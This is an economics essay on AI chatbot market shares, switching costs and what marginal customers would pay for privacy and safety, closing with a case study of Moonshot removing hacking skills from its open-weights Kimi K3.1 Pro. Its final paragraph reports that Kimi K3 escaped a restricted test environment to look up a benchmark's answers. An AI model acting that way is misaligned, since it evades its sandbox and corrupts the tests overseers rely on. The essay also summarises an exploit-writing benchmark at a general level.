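*Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that ChatGPT received over 81 per cent of visits to six chatbots in September. But *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) had reported in June that ChatGPT had less than half the market. Sensor Tower's user counts, cited in *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (Monavista Daily, 2026), help to explain the gap. They give ChatGPT 1.1 billion active users, Google's Gemini 662 million and Anthropic's Claude 245 million. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each, but nearly all of their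 visits go to ChatGPT.

Other measures cover particular groups. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates how much companies spend to use models in their own software. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which leads on that measure. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, counts the American businesses that pay each developer, using data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

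| Measure, 2026 | Largest share | Next largest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to six chatbots | ChatGPT, over 81% | not given | EconoTimes |
| Active users | ChatGPT, 46% | Gemini 28%, Claude 10% | Monavista Daily |
| Main assistant of American users | ChatGPT, 58% | Gemini 25%, Claude 7% | Zou |
| The same users' coding tasks | ChatGPT, 39% | Claude 33%, Gemini 15% | Zou |
| Companies' spending on model access | Anthropic, 55% | OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Menlo Ventures |
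| Businesses on Ramp paying each developer | Anthropic, 45% | OpenAI 41%, SpaceXAI 6% | Kharazian |

The shares in the last row add up to more than the 56.8 per cent of businesses on Ramp that paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) similarly reports that the share of large companies running three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 per cent.

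### How easily customers leave

The leading models are close in ability but can differ on particular work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on an index of many tests run by the research group Epoch AI. But when Epoch's staff graded the models on tasks from their own jobs, Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that OpenAI led the previous generation in mathematics and Anthropic led it in software engineering.

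Prices are falling too. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens (the fragments of text that developers charge for) fell by 21 per cent in a month. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. Falling prices are consistent with strong competition but don't prove it. The average also falls when customers move to cheaper models, and even a monopolist cuts its price when its costs fall far enough.

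Consumers' behaviour is better evidence. The economists Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao studied card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their data covered 174 million consumers (Lisa 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*), of whom 2.9 per cent paid at least one of the four companies in April 2026 (Nordqvist 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). After a year, only 20 to 45 per cent of subscribers were still with their original provider (Kitson 2026, *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*).

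Businesses find it harder to leave. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven per cent said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year. Among the companies that had, 70 per cent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13 per cent needed almost none.

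Suppose switching to a rival's AI model would cost a company $50,000 in engineers' time, and the rival's better safeguards would be worth $20,000 to the company over the life of the system. The company would keep its current model. That model's developer could let its safeguards fall that far behind the rival's without losing the account, but it might lose the company's next project, where there is no existing model to replace.

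### Which users are undecided

A close rival changes which customers are at the margin, as with cable and satellite television. A customer who is ready to switch from one AI developer to another may have no doubts about AI itself.

Suppose a developer would lose 100 subscribers if it raised its monthly price by $1. Ninety would move to a rival, and each of them would pay $1 a month for a new safeguard. The other ten would give up AI, and each of them would pay $6 a month for the safeguard. The marginal subscribers' average valuation is then $1.50. Without the rival, only the ten who would give up AI would be at the margin, and the average would be $6. The rival therefore cuts what the developer can charge for the safeguard by three-quarters, although nobody's opinion of safety has changed. If the subscribers ready to switch were law firms that worried about leaks and would pay more than $6,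 the rival would raise the average instead.

Other subscribers are undecided between a paid plan and a free one, a choice that the single-version model leaves out. Suppose someone values the free version of a chatbot at $5 a month and the paid version at $25, so they would pay $20 to upgrade. If the developer makes both versions safer and each becomes worth $3 more, the upgrade is still worth $20, so the developer can't charge this person anything for the improvement. It could if only subscribers got the safeguard, but then most users would go without it.

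A business that pays by the token can decide whether to use a model one task at a time, rather than deciding on a whole subscription. The relevant margin is then how much safety adds to the value of the last task it gives the model, as in Sheshinski's version of the theory, where each consumer chooses how many units to buy. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer service accounted for 13.3 per cent, up from 0.8 per cent in June, and Kharazian expects much of that work to go to faster, cheaper models. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) likewise describes businesses switching models to save money. These records show that price matters to undecided businesses, but not what those businesses would pay for safety, because safety, ability and price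 all differ between models.

### What people would pay for privacy

Zou's survey includes an experiment that puts prices on three features. Each respondent saw six pairs of hypothetical plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in price, whether people might review the user's conversations, whether the developer would train its models on them, and whether answers included sponsored content.

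Respondents' choices imply that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, keeping reviewers out was worth $15.24, compared with $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive.

These are averages for people who would take some plan. Zou left out the answers of those who chose neither, so the estimates are weak evidence about users who are close to giving up AI. A respondent choosing between two plans has more in common with someone comparing rival developers, but the experiment doesn't measure how close anyone was to leaving their actual assistant. The main estimates also assume that a given feature is worth the same to everyone, which rules out the Spence distortion.

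The respondents may also be unusually keen users. In the survey, 86 per cent had used ChatGPT in the past month, and a quarter of those paid for it themselves, or about 21 per cent of the sample. If the sample were typical of AI users, then even if only a third of American adults used AI assistants, 7 per cent of adults would have a personal ChatGPT plan. That is well above the 2.9 per cent of consumers whose cards showed payments to any of the four developers. Card records may miss some payments, such as those through phone app stores, but the gap is wide enough to be a reason for some caution in applying Zou's dollar figures to ordinary users.

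An experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) gives more direct evidence of how the keenest users compare with others. Participants could place real bids for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Those who used personalised AI bid more than those who didn't, although in theory they should have bid less, since by using it they had already accepted some risk to their privacy.

If marginal users resemble non-users, this result fits the pattern in which the average user values safety more than the marginal user does and the developer provides too little of it. But the experiment compared users with non-users as groups and didn't identify the people who had nearly made the other choice. The label also removed all risk of a leak, which few real certificates could do.

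Trust in AI seems to matter more to whether people would pay than to how much. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked participants what they would pay for AI agents in different parts of their lives. With each additional unit of trust in AI, the odds that someone would pay a monthly fee rose by a factor of 1.52, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 60 per cent. Among those willing to pay, trust had no clear relation to the amount.

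This evidence is closer to the margin between buying and not buying than an average is, but it doesn't show that safety work would bring in buyers at that margin. A developer can gain trust through advertising, and people may both trust AI and pay for it because they enjoy using it.

In the same survey, respondents would pay a median of $8.99 a month for help at work but only $2 for emotional support. Someone who would pay $2 for an AI counsellor may still care a great deal about who can read the conversations.

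In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 829 members of the public in the United States, Australia, China and Germany imagined a medical, financial or educational setting and chose between AI systems with different traits. These choices can show which traits people care about, but a developer setting a price needs to know how much its undecided customers care about them, and those customers may differ from the public.

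### Worry without purchases

A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data discussed that November, found that 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is about 25 times the share of consumers who paid for AI in the card data.

The two figures are compatible. Many of the worried people don't buy AI, and those who do may not be willing to pay more because of their worry. If a developer makes a catastrophe less likely, everyone benefits, so a subscriber who cancels keeps the whole benefit. Even a person who would give up a tenth of their income to prevent the catastrophe may therefore pay nothing extra for the safer chatbot, unless they want to reward its developer on principle or think their subscription will influence what the developer does.

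Privacy is different because a user gets private conversations only from an assistant that provides them. Here too, though, many concerned users hadn't paid. More than 80 per cent of Zou's respondents were concerned about how developers used their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote.

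Those who did know used more protections, such as temporary chats or deleting their history. On average, they used about a third of a protection more, twice the increase associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Zou concludes that users lack information more than they lack interest. That is plausible, but people who care about privacy may also be more likely to look up the policy, and a one-time survey can't separate the two explanations.

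Users also find it hard to judge a developer's trustworthiness before they have tried its product. Of the people who used Claude, 76 per cent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of those who knew of it but didn't use it. The gap may partly reflect people choosing an assistant they already trust. To the extent that using a product creates trust, a developer's reputation for care is weakest among the people it hopes to attract.

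A change in what a developer offers could reveal more than a survey, because users then have to decide whether to stay. Monavista Daily links ChatGPT's falling share partly to annoyance with advertisements, which about 17 per cent of ChatGPT's active users were seeing. Zou's estimate that avoiding sponsored answers is worth $6.46 a month makes this believable. But Gemini was also gaining users because it works well with Google's other products, and the totals can't show how many people left ChatGPT because of the advertisements.

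### Data that would identify marginal users

None of these studies identifies the users at the margin and measures what safety is worth to them. Doing so requires knowing both how close a person is to leaving and how much more that same person would pay for an improvement.

*PRISM-X* (2026) used a method that could supply both. Participants talked to four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least what it cost to provide got the subscription at that cost, and everyone else got nothing. Bids had no effect on the price, so participants had no reason to understate or exaggerate what they would pay. Someone who bid nearly the same amount for two assistants would be ready to switch between them if they cost the same.

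Suppose a study collected such bids for an ordinary assistant, which sells for $20 a month, and for one that is certain not to leak data.

| Bidder | Ordinary assistant | With the guarantee | Value of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $60 | $75 | $15 |
| Accountant | $35 | $45 | $10 |
| Student | $21 | $23 | $2 |
| Hobbyist | $19 | $21 | $2 |
| Sceptic | $5 | $15 | $10 |

The guarantee is worth an average of $7.80 to all five people and $9 to the three who buy at $20. But the student and the hobbyist, who are close to the margin, would pay only $2 for it. A survey of the public would measure the $7.80 average and a survey of users the $9 average, but a profit-seeking developer would act on the $2 figure.

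Bids can also be used to measure how much people value reliability. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents if they succeeded. Someone who cares only about the expected payment and bids 25 cents must think they have about a 50 per cent chance of success. If a more reliable tool raised that chance to 80 per cent, they should bid 40 cents, so the improvement would be worth 15 cents to them.

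A developer could learn about its marginal customers without collecting any bids. It could randomly offer either a discount or an extra protection to subscribers who start to cancel. If a $1 discount led 200 in every 10,000 to stay and the protection led 300 to stay, the protection would be worth about $1.50 to marginal subscribers. The calculation is the same as in the newspaper example, but it works only if subscribers understand the protection and trust it.

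If a developer's security failure became public, outside researchers could use payment card records to compare its cancellations in the following weeks with those at its rivals, and to check whether former subscribers started paying another developer or none. They would need to account for new models released around the same time, which also lead people to switch. Even then, they would be measuring the effect of the news, which may differ from the value of preventing the failure.

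### Moonshot and the hacking test

Developers sometimes make a model safer in ways that visibly reduce its abilities. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can now download the model's weights, the files needed to run and modify it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before release.

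Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains how Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts. Moonshot gave the model a short hint and the source code of software, such as the Linux kernel, that had a recently disclosed flaw. The model had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its own choosing. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 per cent of tasks, and the released version on 81 per cent. The failure rate doubled, but the released version still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which succeeded on 33.3 per cent.

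The people most likely to gain from Moonshot's cut were those whose systems an attacker might otherwise have broken into. Their gain depends on what else the attacker could use. DeepSeek offers an open model that scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's test. For an attacker who picks the better of the two models, the cut lowered the best available score from 90.5 to 85.7 per cent. That loss of 4.8 points of hacking ability is about half of what Moonshot removed from its own model. Attackers would lose the rest only if DeepSeek made a similar cut.

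*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also suggests that the protection was limited. In its tests, the released model matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks built for practising attacks. No open model had reached that level before.

Security teams probably lost something, because they use the same hacking skills to find weaknesses before criminals do. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their software, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Most other programmers may have lost little. The company kept general coding material in the training, and the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it also ranked above OpenAI's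 GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of general ability. But the comparison between versions with and without the cuts covers only hacking, so the effect on other work is unknown.

Whether the cut lost Moonshot any revenue depends on which customers were marginal, meaning undecided about whether to pay. Suppose 1,000 people pay for the model through Moonshot's own service. A hundred are security testers who would each pay $10 a month to have the missing skills back, and the other 900 are ordinary programmers who don't care. The customers' total loss is then worth $1,000 a month. If all the marginal customers are programmers, Moonshot can keep its price and its number of customers, so it loses nothing. If a fifth of them are testers, the marginal customers value the missing skills at an average of $2 a month, and Moonshot has to lower its price by that much to keep 1,000 customers. It then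 loses $2,000 a month, twice the customers' loss. The second case is quite possible, because a tester who misses the skills can switch to DeepSeek.

In both cases, the potential victims of an attack don't pay Moonshot to protect them, and neither do the people who download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Some customers may have preferred to buy from a more careful company, but none of the evidence about the release shows this.

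Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also had reasons to worry about governments. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that search for vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have trained most of the model before then, but it may have seen such rules coming. Kimi K3 had also attracted scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Such pressure, or the company's principles, explains the cut more easily than its marginal customers' willingness to pay.
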